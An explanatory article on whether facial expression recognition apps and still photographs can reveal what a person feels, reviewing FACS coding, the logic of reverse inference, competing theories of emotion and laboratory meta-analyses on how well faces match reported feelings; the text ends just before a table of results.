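# Can a still image of a face show what a person feels?

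## What it means to infer an emotion from a face

Facial expression recognition (FER) is software that assigns an expression or emotion label to an image or video of a face. Developers have built it into phone apps and cloud services, most of which use the six so-called basic categories that psychologists have studied for decades: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Scientists dispute whether such a label indicates what the person in the picture feels. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because people use the same word, such as "sad", to make quite different claims.

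Suppose a mood-tracking app photographs its user one morning and the screen then shows "sad, 82%". Products of this general kind exist: the maker of one iPhone journal promises, in the App Store's *aiMood* listing, to "decode your emotions" from a daily selfie. Someone who believes the screen may be accepting up to three claims:

1. Certain muscles had moved when the camera took the picture, pulling the lip corners down, say, and the inner brows up.
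2. Other people looking at the picture would call the face sad.
3. The user feels sad.

A person's expression, and the emotion viewers see in it, can easily differ from what the person feels. An actor playing a widow can look sad to viewers without feeling sad, and a grieving person whose face is still feels sad without looking it.

Vendors and researchers differ in which of the claims on this list they make. Rekognition, the image-analysis service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), returns a label such as HAPPY, SAD or CONFUSED with a confidence between 0 and 100. The *Emotion* page in AWS's documentation for programmers warns that the result is "not a determination of the person's internal emotional state", since a person pretending to look sad might not be sad. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* (2025) used similar software on people in video calls and described the results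 as changes in outward appearance, which is only the first claim. The aiMood listing makes the third claim.

The 82% is a confidence score that the picture fits the label "sad." What counts as fitting depends on how the developer's training pictures were labeled, so the score alone doesn't establish which claim is meant. Users can't conclude from it that there is an 82% chance the person is sad.

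### Describing a face without naming an emotion

Scientists can check the claim about muscles most directly. Their standard tool is the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the American psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, building on the work of the Swedish anatomist Carl-Herman Hjortsjö. A FACS coder lists each visible movement in a picture or video as a numbered action unit (AU) and grades its intensity. For example, AU4 is a lowering of the brow and AU12 is a pulling up of the lip corners. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review of the evidence on faces and emotions, stresses that FACS only describes movements and that a list of action units implies nothing about what the person feels.

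Coders train for many weeks, and experts reach agreement of about .80 on individual units. Software can do some of this coding. According to Barrett and colleagues, it matched expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, frontal, posed faces. In a 2017 contest on less controlled images, accuracy fell below 83%, and a combined score for missed and false detections, which runs from 0 to 1, stayed under .65. Those figures are old, and the reviewers expected improvement, but they show that a selfie in a dim kitchen is harder to code than a laboratory portrait, even before anyone tries to infer an emotion from it.

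A facial configuration is a pattern of such movements. Researchers have proposed one for each of the six basic emotion categories, and Barrett and colleagues list them as follows:

| Emotion category | Action units | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 4 + 5 + 7 + 23 | A scowl: lowered brows, raised upper lids, tight lower lids and lips |
| Disgust | 10 | Raised upper lip |
| Fear | 1 + 2 + 5, or 5 + 20 | Raised brows and upper lids, or raised upper lids and stretched lips |
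| Happiness | 6 + 12 | A smile with raised cheeks |
| Sadness | 1 + 4 + 15, with 11 or 17 | A frown: inner brows up and together, lip corners down, with a deeper fold beside the nose or a raised chin |
| Surprise | 1 + 2 + 5 + 26 | Raised brows and upper lids, dropped jaw |

("Frown" in this literature means the downturned mouth of the sad configuration. The angry one is a scowl.)

One version of the fear configuration differs from surprise only in the jaw. The lists also vary between research groups. A more recent catalogue that Barrett and colleagues reprint lists five units for disgust, including a visible tongue, and includes AU6, the raised cheek of the happy face, in sadness as well. By their account, Charles Darwin stipulated the configurations in 1872, inspired by photographs and drawings, rather than discovering them by measuring people in emotional states. Theories of emotion differ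 on whether each configuration is the typical form of its emotion or one of many things an angry or frightened person might do.

The happy configuration is called the Duchenne smile. Its reputation as a sign of real happiness rests on AU6, which wrinkles the outer corners of the eyes. According to *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles*, Frank and Ekman speculated that most people can move AU12 at will but only about 20% can control AU6, so a smile with both looked hard to fake. Sheldon and colleagues extended this idea in *Duchenne Smiles as Honest Signals of Chronic Positive Mood* (2021), arguing that unhappy people find such smiles difficult to produce. A reply, *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express*, reviewed the studies they had cited and found none that unanimously supported Duchenne smiles as *solely* indicators of felt pleasure. Much of the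 disagreement is about the word "solely", since a smile can accompany happiness more often than not and still appear on people who are not happy.

### Posed faces, spontaneous faces and single frames

A posed expression is a face somebody makes on request or in order to communicate, whether or not they feel the emotion. A spontaneous expression occurs during an emotional episode without anyone asking for it. Two partly separate nerve pathways produce these two kinds of expression. Some of the clearest evidence comes from neurological patients, some of whom can smile on request but do not smile when something pleasant happens, while others show the opposite pattern (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025, *Faking It Isn’t Making It*). In most people the pathways work together, so Dawel and colleagues expect a "pure" readout of emotion to be rare.

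Most of the photographs in psychological research are posed. For some of the best-known collections, researchers told the models which parts of the face to move without mentioning emotion; for others, they named an emotion and asked the models to show it. Dawel and colleagues want researchers to make more use of two alternatives. One is spontaneous faces recorded in a laboratory, where the researchers know what the person was watching and can ask how it felt. The other is naturalistic faces from ordinary life, which include polite smiles and other social posing, and for which the person's feelings are often unknown. A selfie taken for a mood tracker is hard to classify because it comes from ordinary life, but the person in it is holding the camera and may well pose for it.

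A photograph also doesn't show how a face moves over time. Straulino, Scarpazza and colleagues (2025), in *The portrait of Dorian Gray*, used infrared cameras to track markers on the mouth corners and eyebrows. They found that people's posed smiles were wider and faster than the smiles they produced while watching comedy scenes or videos of happy people. A still image can't show that difference in speed, though a video can. It also doesn't show the person's resting face for comparison. To allow for differences in anatomy, Straulino and colleagues computed how far the markers had moved from their closest position, which requires more than one frame. In a single picture, someone whose mouth turns down at rest could look much like someone pulling their lip corners down.

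### Three research questions

Dawel and colleagues argue that the field has conflated three questions about faces. The first is how predictably people's faces move when they are in a given emotional state (production). A researcher might check whether people who report feeling happy smile more than people who do not. The second is how well observers' judgments match the person's actual state (perceptual accuracy). The third is how observers label or react to a face based on its appearance, regardless of what the person feels (perception alone).

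Posed photographs can answer only the question about perception, because the model had no relevant emotion for observers to identify. Researchers have nevertheless often scored answers to such photographs as percentages "correct" and called the result emotion recognition. High agreement among observers does not justify this scoring, since people also agree about emoticons. They report emotions in neutral faces and even in printed letters, with a consensus similar to that for facial expressions, according to *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* (2026). Participants in a labelling experiment may be working out what people would usually call the face, without thinking about the person's state of mind.

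Mixing up the questions can reverse a finding. In an experiment from the late 1970s that Dawel and colleagues describe, people with paranoid schizophrenia and healthy controls judged whether the person they saw was expecting an electric shock. The patients did worse than the controls when the faces were posed but better when the faces were spontaneous.

Even if the app perfectly predicted what observers would say, that would not establish the third claim. The user's friends might all call the face sad and be wrong about what the person feels.

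### From the face back to the feeling

Anyone who sees a smile and concludes that the person is happy has made what Barrett and colleagues call a reverse inference, from an observed face back to the state that may have caused it. The quantity they need is a conditional probability:

p(emotion category | facial configuration)

An app that labels a frowning user sad relies on a high p(sadness | frown), the probability that a person is sad given that they are frowning. A production study typically estimates the reverse, p(frown | sadness), which is how often sad people frown. People confuse the two without noticing, though they can differ greatly.

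*Focusing on Mouth Movement to Improve Genuine Smile Recognition* reports FACS coding of 40 genuine and 40 posed smiles. Coders found more than a trace of AU6 in 37 of the genuine smiles and 7 of the posed ones, so the probability of AU6 given a genuine smile was 37/40, or 92.5%. A viewer who starts from the face needs the probability of a genuine smile given AU6. This was 37/44, or about 84%, because 37 of the 44 smiles with AU6 were genuine. The first probability depends only on the genuine smiles, but the second also depends on how many posed smiles the researchers included, and it would drop if they added more.

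Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for a justified reverse inference, which they take from the field of psychological measurement:

- Reliability: the configuration appears when the emotion is present. If a frown is a reliable sign of sadness, then most people who are sad will frown.
- Specificity: the configuration is absent when the emotion is absent. People who are tired, bored or concentrating should not be frowning more than chance would predict.
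- Generalizability: the pattern holds across studies, situations and populations. Frowns should go with sadness among people born blind and in remote villages as they do among American students.
- Validity: there is good evidence that the person really is in the state. When someone frowns, a measure that does not rest on anybody's opinion should also point to sadness.

If a configuration fails any of these, they recommend calling it a frown or a scowl and leaving emotion words out of it.

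Reliability is easy to overrate because researchers usually test it against chance. Barrett and colleagues adopt a scale on which rates of 70% to 90% count as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. A rate of 30% can be statistically significant even if sad people mostly do something else with their faces. Reliability also doesn't account for how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion. Someone who always scowls when angry, but also scowls when not angry, would look like perfect evidence for the theory on reliability alone.

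The specificity condition rules out any facial configuration that appears above chance in another mental state. A cue can fail this test and still make one emotion more likely than it was before. The four conditions therefore determine when a frown counts as *the* expression of sadness, but not how much a frown should change the estimated probability that someone is sad. That change depends on how common sadness and frowning are to begin with.

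### What to check the face against

Validity is the hardest criterion to test, and Barrett and colleagues say that studies almost never address it. To find out whether frowns reveal sadness, a researcher needs a way to tell who is sad without looking at their faces.

*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) pooled 202 studies that measured activity of the autonomic nervous system, such as heart rate, breathing and sweating, while researchers induced emotions in adults in the laboratory. Across the emotion categories, 59.4% of the autonomic variables showed increases. But the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one category from another, and episodes of the same emotion differed considerably. The method of induction, such as film or imagery, explained little of that variation. In anger, blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same, and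 it rises in other emotions too.

Lisa Feldman Barrett co-wrote both this analysis and the 2019 review, and she defends a theory that predicts this variability, so the opposing explanation should also be considered. According to Siegel and colleagues, the psychologist Robert Levenson holds that laboratory methods may evoke emotions too weak to produce the distinct bodily patterns that stronger ones would. He may be right, but researchers would still have no bodily test for sadness that they could use today.

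Later work has not supplied a measure of emotion that is independent of self-report. *A Multi-Component Model of Emotion Response Convergence* (2025) reviews evidence that autonomic measures do not always change together. *More than labels* (2024) describes earlier work by the same researchers in which different brain regions predicted fear depending on whether the situation involved heights or spiders. However, *Beyond Valence and Arousal* (2025) reports a reanalysis in which physical measurements of the face predicted specific emotion labels, beyond how pleasant and how activated a person feels. This is evidence that the face carries information, but the participants chose the labels themselves, so the study still relied on self-report.

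Research on bodily signs of emotion nearly always relies on what people say they feel, for a slightly circular reason. To discover that some pattern in the body marks anger, a scientist must first identify moments when people are angry, usually by asking them.

Asking people what they feel is an imperfect method, because they have to notice a state, judge it and find a word for it. Some people struggle to find the word, a difficulty that clinicians call alexithymia. Barrett and colleagues add that a person can be in an emotional state without being aware of it. The alternatives to asking are no better. A researcher can count everybody who watched a sad film as sad, but Dawel and colleagues object that people react differently to the same film. Or the researcher can have observers judge the participants, but this again confuses how a person seems with how a person feels. This is why Barrett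 and colleagues advise readers of emotion studies to replace "accuracy" with "agreement".

If self-reports measure feelings poorly, it is also hard to explain why facial expressions fail to match them. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* (2026), scores for positive facial expression rose with self-rated joy, but scores for negative expression showed no significant correlation with self-rated sadness in any group. The researchers suspect that the sad videos moved people's faces too little for the software to detect. Participants may also have rated their joy more accurately than their sadness, and a correlation between faces and reports cannot show which explanation is right.

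An app might label a user's face "sad, 82%" when the user would honestly say they feel fine. The developer could reply that the app has detected sadness the user hasn't noticed, and for some users that might be true. But a test that scores the software against self-report counts every such case as an error. At best, it can show that the software's labels match what users would say if asked. No bodily or neural measure can yet settle whether the label or the self-report is right.

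## What theories of emotion say a face can show

Anyone who reads an emotion from a face assumes something about what makes faces move, and psychologists have several rival theories about this. If the morning selfie shows a scowl this time, the user may be angry, may be warning somebody off, or may just have run into an obstacle, depending on the theory.

### Emotions with faces of their own

Most six-label software fits best with basic emotion theory, whose supporters usually trace it to Charles Darwin. In 1872 Darwin argued that most expressions are remnants of movements that were once useful. In *Inside-Out*, Crivelli and Fridlund, who are critics of the modern theory, illustrate his idea with a sneer, which would be left over from an ancestor's bite. Darwin did not think that expressions had evolved to communicate feelings. He was arguing against the anatomist Charles Bell, who believed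 that God had given humans certain facial muscles for that purpose. Still, if the same state of mind regularly sets off the same movement, observers can learn about that state from the movement, whatever its origin.

In the 1960s the American psychologist Silvan Tomkins proposed a small set of innate "primary affects", each with its own trigger and facial configuration. Paul Ekman turned this into a theory that psychologists could test. In his account, an event such as an insult sets off an emotion, and an innate "affect program" then moves the face in a distinctive pattern. Ekman wrote in 1980 that an emotion looks the same on everybody's face, wherever they come from, unless they try to hide it. The psychologist James Russell quotes this claim in *Debate* (Cordaro, Fridlund and colleagues, 2015), a written exchange between supporters and critics of the theory.

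According to the evolutionary argument for the theory, emotions prepare people for problems that humans have always faced, such as an attacker or a crying infant. A fast, organized reaction helps the person who has it, and if the reaction is visible, it also helps others respond. If anger evolved in this way, we would expect angry faces to be similar across cultures. Ekman and Friesen found early support in New Guinea, where people matched photographs of posed faces to stories about emotions.

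People also smile when they are miserable. Ekman and Friesen explained this with display rules, learned norms about what to show and to whom. Russell's examples from his own society are downcast eyes at funerals and smiles at parties. Ekman's best-known evidence for such rules came from an experiment in which American and Japanese participants watched a disgusting film. The two groups made similar faces when they watched in private but different faces in a social situation. Ekman concluded that the private faces were the universal expressions and that display rules had produced the public ones.

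Russell objects that the researchers never specified in advance which rule the Japanese participants would follow. Their only evidence for a rule was that the predicted expression didn't appear. The two groups might instead have felt different emotions in company, or paid attention to different things. A theorist who can invoke a display rule whenever a face doesn't match the theory will never have to give it up.

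In 1997 Ekman accepted that some people follow display rules even when alone, out of habit or because they imagine how others would react. Fridlund (2015), in *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later*, asks how anyone could then verify that the faces in the private screening were free of such rules. The same doubt applies to the face of someone alone with a phone camera.

If the classic theory is right, a scowl in a selfie is good evidence of anger, unless the person is faking it. The theory also implies that some expressions are better evidence than others. Social norms often call for a smile but seldom for a scowl, so many unhappy people will smile, making smiles less specific to happiness. Angry people will often hide their scowls, so anger won't reliably produce a visible scowl, but a scowl that does appear should be a better guide to anger than a smile is to happiness.

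### More emotions and more channels

Leading supporters of basic emotion theory have since revised it. Keltner, Sauter and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expression*, still hold that expressions tend to go with distinct feelings and bodily responses, that cultures share them to some degree, and that they have precursors in other mammals. But they count more than 20 emotions, and they look for them in the voice, posture, gaze and touch as well as in the face.

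Some of these emotions would be hard to identify from a picture of a face. Embarrassment involves a controlled smile, but also a lowered head and averted eyes. Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who defended the revised theory in the 2015 debate, say gratitude has no distinct facial expression, though people can communicate it by touching someone's arm. *The expression of awe* (Keltner and Monroy, 2026) describes mouth and eye movements, short vocal sounds and an upward turn of the head that unfold in a coordinated way. A still image might record the mouth and eyes, but not the sound or the timing.

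Keltner and colleagues' catalogue of configurations also contains very similar entries for some labels. Happiness and amusement share the same five facial action units, and amusement adds only a head tilted back. The lowered brow, AU4, appears in the configurations for anger, confusion, fear, pain and sadness.

In this version of the theory, an emotion doesn't have to come with its prototype, the most typical expression. Ekman himself had described some 60 variants of the angry face. In *Understanding Multimodal Emotional Expressions*, Keltner and Cordaro (2015) describe the associations between an emotion and a person's behavior as probabilistic, and they compare cultural differences to accents shaped by display rules. In one study that Keltner and colleagues describe, people in five cultures acted out 22 emotions without words. About half of each person's expressive behavior followed a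 pattern common to all five cultures, and about a quarter followed a pattern specific to that person's culture. But these expressions were posed, so the study doesn't show what people do when they feel the emotion.

In the exchange published by Cordaro and colleagues, Keltner and Cordaro concede much to their critics about the link between facial movement and feeling. They put the correlation between the predicted muscle movements and self-reported emotion at .25 to .40, so differences in reported emotion would account for about 6% to 16% of the differences in facial movement. They attribute part of this weakness to laboratory situations that hardly resemble real danger or provocation, and part to people reporting their emotions after the fact. Even so, they conclude that the facial patterns are "only weakly associated with the experience of emotion".

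Cowen (2019), in *Mapping the passions*, argues that faces aren't shown to be uninformative just because people don't make the prototypical expressions of six emotions when researchers expect them to. For example, a participant who has to give a speech in an experiment meant to cause fear might smile with embarrassment. A researcher with only six labels would probably record happiness, the closest match, and count the case as a mismatch between feeling and face. People also evaluate the same event differently, so the participant may never have felt the fear that the researcher intended. Cowen estimates that the six categories capture at most 30% of the variation in the emotional experiences people reliably report, and at most 30% of the variation in the expressions they reliably recognize.

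Cowen's argument is a good reply to anyone who infers from studies of six emotions that faces reveal nothing. It doesn't show that a longer list of labels would match what people feel, because Cowen's maps of facial expression are based on what observers recognize in the expressions. It is also little help to the developer of a six-label app, because if Cowen is right, the app's labels are too coarse to describe most of what its users feel.

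### Emotions that vary with the situation

In Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, "anger" is a word for a varied collection of episodes that have no single feature in common. The supplement to the 2019 review that she co-wrote, *Facial Expressions of Emotion*, models this view on Darwin's account of species in *On the Origin of Species*. A species is a population of individuals that differ from one another, and its "typical" member is an abstraction that may not exist. By this reasoning, the typical angry face is also an abstraction.

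Barrett proposes that the brain draws on past experience to assemble an emotion category on the spot, to suit a person's goal in the situation. Someone angry in a negotiation may smile to keep the other side talking. The same person, angry at a driver who has just cut in, may scowl to frighten him. The expression helps the person pursue the goal, so it changes when the goal changes. People learn these patterns within a culture.

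The theory predicts that any one facial configuration will have low reliability and specificity across people and situations. According to the supplement, theorists of this kind predict "a lot of expressive variation" in advance, which is an advantage over explaining each missing scowl afterward with a display rule. The theory also fits the variability that Siegel and colleagues found in bodily responses. But predicting that faces will vary is easier than predicting which face a given person will make, and low correlations between faces and feelings are compatible with several other theories, including the revised version of basic emotion theory.

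Faces can still be informative under Barrett's theory. Episodes of an emotion can share features within a particular situation, so a regular opponent might learn to recognize a chess player's anger at losing. A mood tracker could in principle learn one user's habits in one recurring setting. But if the theory is right, no general rule for reading scowls as anger will work for every person in every situation.

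### Faces as tools for dealing with other people

Alan Fridlund began his career as a basic emotion researcher and published with Ekman before he rejected the theory. His objection drew on the study of animal communication, where researchers had stopped treating signals as automatic readouts of an animal's internal state and had begun to ask what the animal gains by signaling. Fridlund asked what people gain by their facial expressions, and called his account the behavioral ecology view.

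In Fridlund's theory, each familiar facial configuration has a social function. A smile is an invitation to friendship or play, a sad face is an appeal for help, and a scowl is a threat. A "fear" face predicts submission or withdrawal, and a "disgust" face indicates rejection. According to Fridlund, research participants match faces to phrases like "back off or I'll attack" as often as to words like "anger".

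In the 2015 debate, the moderator, philosopher Andrea Scarantino, objected that announcing one's intentions would seem to help an opponent as much as announcing one's feelings. Fridlund answered that a face conveys only a possible next step in a negotiation. A threatening face means that an attack may follow if the other person doesn't back down. If the other person does back down, both avoid a fight.

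Ekman and his colleagues also objected that people make faces when nobody is there. Fridlund replied that solitary people often imagine company, as when they daydream, grieve or rehearse an argument. In his experiments, people sitting alone smiled more if they believed that a friend was taking part elsewhere. Researchers could use imagined audiences to explain away inconvenient results, as they could with display rules, but these experiments avoid that problem because Fridlund varied whether people believed a friend was taking part.

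On this view, a user who scowls at a mood-tracking app may be addressing the app or whoever will see the picture later. The viewer might learn what the user wants from them, but not necessarily what the user feels. Fridlund gives the example of a used-car salesman whose Duchenne smiles win over nearly every customer. A buyer needs to know whether the smile predicts a fair deal, not whether the salesman is happy.

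Fridlund claims that a display is not *necessarily* connected to any one emotion, since people can seek company whether they are happy or unhappy. Keltner and Cordaro accept that faces signal intentions, but reply that intentions and feelings usually go together. If so, a scowl that works as a threat would still be indirect evidence of anger. Fridlund doesn't offer a rival estimate of how closely intentions and feelings are linked, because he thinks scientists have no way of confirming whether a person is happy, which an estimate would require. This skepticism also limits what he can claim, since without a way to confirm happiness, nobody could show that smiles and happiness are unrelated.

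Crivelli and Fridlund renewed the criticism of basic emotion theory in 2019, arguing that supporters have revised it so often that it may have become impossible to refute. They also cite a count of 92 definitions of "emotion" in English-language experimental psychology alone. The theory's defenders replied that this critique addressed an outdated version limited to six facial expressions, and ignored work on other emotions and on other channels, such as voice and posture. They are right that the theory has changed, and the new version does suggest tests. For example, researchers could check whether face, voice and posture together track self-reports better than the face does alone. In 2015 Keltner and Cordaro noted that few if any studies had examined how these channels vary together during an emotion.

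In one of the revisions, Keltner and Cordaro treat subjective experience as one criterion for an emotion, but not an essential one. Fridlund joked that a study showing that happier people smile more would now need a footnote explaining that happy people don't have to feel happy. If an emotion can occur without the feeling, evidence that a face signals the emotion is not yet evidence that the person feels it.

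Brian Parkinson, a social psychologist at Oxford, doubts that faces express private states at all. His *Aligning Social Relations with Faces, Words, and Emotions* argues that people use their faces to direct attention and to adjust their relations with others. A scowl is more likely to convey "I am angry with you" or "I am angry about this" than to reveal a feeling with no object, and its meaning often depends on where the eyes are pointing. A selfie usually leaves out whatever the person taking it is angry about, and their gaze doesn't help identify it because they are probably looking at the phone. Parkinson also expects scowls in only some cases of anger, because reading about structural inequality calls for different bodily preparation than facing someone who has just insulted you.

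### Movements that reflect evaluations

Klaus Scherer's component process model assigns meaning to individual facial movements rather than to the whole configuration. A person evaluates an event through a series of checks, such as whether it is new and whether it helps or hinders a goal, and the results drive movements of the face. Someone who hears a strange noise from the engine might raise their brows, then lower them when the car won't start. An observer who saw the lowered brows could infer that the person had met an obstacle without having to decide whether they were angry, confused or making an effort. That would help explain why lowered brows (AU4) appear in so many of the configurations that Keltner and colleagues list.

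Russell suggests something similar for fear. In his example, Sally meets a bear, and her eyes widen and her brows rise. Russell guesses that her face moves because she is scanning her surroundings for an escape route, rather than because she feels afraid. If he is right, a person searching a room without fear would make the same face, and a frightened person would not make it without a reason to search. He points to an experiment in which people who reported fear during a horror film clip rarely showed the "fear" configuration.

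An app built on these ideas would give a scowl a more modest label than "angry", such as "obstacle" or "effort". That label might be easier to defend, but a single frame would still be a poor basis for it, because Scherer's checks happen in sequence and a photograph doesn't show which movement came first. An evaluation is also as private as a feeling, so researchers would still have to ask people whether they had met an obstacle. And the model allows different sequences of checks to produce the same emotion, so anger could come with a range of faces. According to the supplement to Barrett and colleagues' review, published experiments have hardly explored how wide that range is.

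### Where the theorists agree, and where they part

Near the end of the 2015 debate, Scarantino asked whether everyone now accepted that facial displays and discrete emotions don't correspond one to one. Russell agreed outright. Keltner and Cordaro had already said that the patterns vary with the person and the context. Fridlund rejected the question because he doesn't accept "discrete emotions" or "prototypical facial displays" as scientific categories. He compared it to asking how phlogiston relates to dragons. None of them believes that one facial configuration accompanies every instance of an emotion.

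Russell, Keltner and Cordaro also agree that research should move beyond snapshots. Russell considers the method fundamentally flawed for the purpose it has served, while Keltner and Cordaro defend it as a useful first attempt in a young science. *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* quotes the art historian Ernst Gombrich on the "melody" of an expression, which he thought no snapshot could capture.

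Some of the remaining disagreement may come from theorists answering different questions. In *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023) compared the theories using the biologist Niko Tinbergen's distinction between a behavior's function, evolution, causation and development. Their summary of that comparison, *Beyond right and wrong* (van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret, 2025), defines an emotion as a bodily response that promotes survival, and a feeling as the mental representation of the changes that response involves. They argue that basic emotion theorists mainly ask how emotions evolved, while Barrett's theory is mainly about what causes feelings. For example, people smile with many different feelings, but pulling back the lips and the corners of the mouth seems to appease others in aggressive encounters across primate species, including humans. In *A multi-level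 framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, Al-Shawaf, Lewis and Acevedo (2026) likewise separate emotions from their expressions, and individual functions from social ones.

This division of labor helps explain how a smile could have an ancient function and still be a poor guide to happiness. But Barrett and her co-authors responded to the 2023 article with a commentary on what they saw as its errors. The two theories also make competing predictions about photographs, because they differ on how often an angry person's face will resemble the prototype.

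Van Heijst and colleagues (2023) report a consensus among theorists on at least five basic emotions: happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust. The review they cite compared models proposed by basic emotion theorists, so it provides little evidence that Barrett, Russell or Fridlund agree. Even universal agreement that anger is a basic emotion would not show how often angry people scowl.

The theories disagree most deeply about why expressions vary. When an angry person doesn't scowl, a classic basic emotion theorist looks for something that interfered, such as a display rule or an effort to stay calm. Supporters of the revised theory expect a range of expressions around a prototype. Barrett thinks nothing interfered, because the person made the face the situation called for. If variation obscures an underlying signal, a developer should be able to improve an inaccurate app with more emotion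 labels, recordings of voice and posture, and pictures of people who aren't hiding anything. If variation is normal, better pictures will help much less than information about the person and the situation.

A mood tracker could work from a mere correlation between smiling and happiness, even if theorists haven't settled what causes a smile, as long as the correlation is strong and holds where people use the app. Scarantino asked Russell whether happiness might make smiling more likely in the way that smoking makes cancer more likely. Russell replied that such a link would only be a starting point, and that researchers would still have to find out what about happiness causes smiling, and under what conditions. Those conditions matter in practice. Suppose people smile mainly because they are in company, and company also tends to make them happy. Smiles would then predict happiness fairly well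 in party photographs, but could fail to predict it in selfies that people take alone.

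## Laboratory experiments that compare faces with reported feelings

Since the 1920s, psychologists have tested the link between feelings and facial expressions by provoking emotions in the laboratory and recording people's faces. They call the strength of this link coherence. For disgust, coherence is high if people wrinkle their noses when they feel disgusted, and wrinkle them more when the feeling is stronger.

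### From a film clip to a number

Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann (2013), in *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression*, divide the standard experiment into four steps:

1. Induce an emotion, for example with a film clip, a joke, a bad smell or a rigged game.
2. Check that it worked, usually by asking the participants what they felt and how strongly.
3. Measure the face. Trained coders can list the action units in a recording, observers can rate it, or electrodes on the skin can pick up the activity of particular muscles (electromyography, or EMG).
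4. Calculate how closely the facial movements match the reported emotions.

*Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context* (Namba, Kabir and colleagues, 2017) is based on recordings of 31 students at Hiroshima University. Each student sat alone and watched film clips chosen to cause surprise, amusement, disgust or sadness, while a camera in the screen secretly filmed them. After each clip, they rated 16 emotions from 0 to 8. The experimenters then told the students about the filming, and one refused to let the recordings be used. Two people who did not know the hypothesis picked the frame with the clearest reaction to each clip, and a certified coder listed its action units.

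The first ten participants rated themselves as more embarrassed and confused than amused by a scene from *When Harry Met Sally* that was meant to amuse them, so the experimenters replaced it with a clip called *Torololo Cat*. Without the ratings, they might have mistaken embarrassed faces for amused ones.

The final step requires choosing who counts as feeling an emotion and how much of the expected expression has to appear, and these choices can change the result several-fold. In one experiment, people watched the scene from *The Shining* in which Jack Nicholson comes after his wife with an axe. According to *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar*, 14 viewers reported only disgust, and 1 of them (7%) made the facial movements that go with it. For the same experiment, Reisenzein and colleagues include all 22 viewers whose main emotion was disgust and accept a wrinkled nose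 on its own, which 8 of them (36%) showed.

Other choices raise the figure further. If a film has several disgusting moments and researchers count everyone who reacts to at least one, they will overestimate how often a single moment of disgust shows. A study of people who fear blood reported disgusted faces in 79% of them and in 67% of a comparison group, but its coders counted a lowered brow as a sign of disgust, which most researchers don't.

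### Comparing people with each other or with themselves

Besides counting the participants who make the expected movement, researchers can calculate two kinds of correlation between facial movements and reported feelings. A between-person correlation shows whether people who report more amusement also smile more. A within-person correlation shows whether each participant smiles more at the jokes they find funnier.

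Between-person and within-person correlations can differ a lot. Imagine that Ana grins at everything and rates most jokes 4 out of 10, while Ben barely moves his mouth and rates most jokes 8. Comparing Ana with Ben would suggest that amused people smile less, even if both smile more at the jokes they like best. Within-person correlations avoid this problem, and Reisenzein and colleagues consider them the most informative measure. In the humor studies they review, between-person correlations typically ranged from .32 to .57, and within-person correlations from .56 to .73.

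The higher within-person figures could in principle apply to a mood tracker that follows one user for months, because it can learn how that user's face usually looks. An app that labels a new user's first selfie has no earlier images of that person to compare it with, so the between-person figures apply.

### How strong the link is on average

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled the available studies of the six basic emotion categories in three meta-analyses. The average co-occurrence of emotion and expression was .13 in studies that used FACS to look for full configurations, and .23 when the analysis also included partial configurations and other coding systems. The average correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and that of the predicted expression was .30.

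Barrett and colleagues summarize an earlier version of this work, which covered 76 studies and 4,487 people. Its co-occurrence figure of .22 was the average proportion of emotional events in which the configuration appeared. If the later figures are read the same way, people in one of the six emotional states made the full predicted face about one time in eight, and at least part of it a little less than one time in four. On the scale that Barrett and colleagues use, the rate for the full face is too low to count even as weak evidence of reliability, while the rate for at least part of it is just high enough to count as weak.

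The results behind these averages differed widely between emotions. In the earlier version, the proportions ranged from .11 to .35 and the correlations from .06 to .45. In the 2021 analysis, the link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Durán and Fernández-Dols also found that results varied between samples, and they concluded that the six emotions "do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial signal".

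Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They pointed out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects that earlier meta-analyses had reported in personality and social psychology. They also objected that Durán and Fernández-Dols had excluded within-person designs from their main analyses and had not counted studies of "amusement" as studies of happiness. They argued that including both would have made the association even larger.

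The complaint about exclusions is fair, since it concerns the most informative type of design and the emotion that shows most clearly on the face. Whether amusement is a kind of happiness is partly a matter of definition. In Ekman's theory it is, though many theorists don't regard amusement as a typical emotion at all. But counting amusement would mainly raise the figure for happiness and would not improve the evidence that angry people scowl.

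The comparison with the rest of social psychology is less helpful for deciding whether to believe an app. Social psychologists often want to know whether two things are related at all, and a small effect can be important for a theory. A correlation of .30 means that differences in reported emotion account for about 9% of the differences in expression. If both measures follow a bell curve, the person with the stronger feeling in a randomly chosen pair will also have the stronger expression about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

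The two sides disagree more about what "reliably" means than about the size of the link. Witkower, Rule and Tracy call a link reliable if it recurs across studies and is not due to chance. Durán and Fernández-Dols asked whether people who feel an emotion regularly show the predicted facial expression. Dawel and colleagues, who cite both sides, describe the relationship as better than chance but "weak and variable".

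An observer can infer anger from a scowl only if scowls occur specifically with anger as well as reliably, as Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) note in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*. Barrett and colleagues point out that most of the pooled studies never reported how often the facial configuration appeared when the emotion was absent, so neither version of the meta-analysis they describe could estimate specificity.

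### Amusement shows, and most other emotions often don't

Reisenzein and colleagues reviewed the laboratory studies of each emotion separately. The table gives the ranges in those studies, excluding the one that counted lowered brows as disgust.

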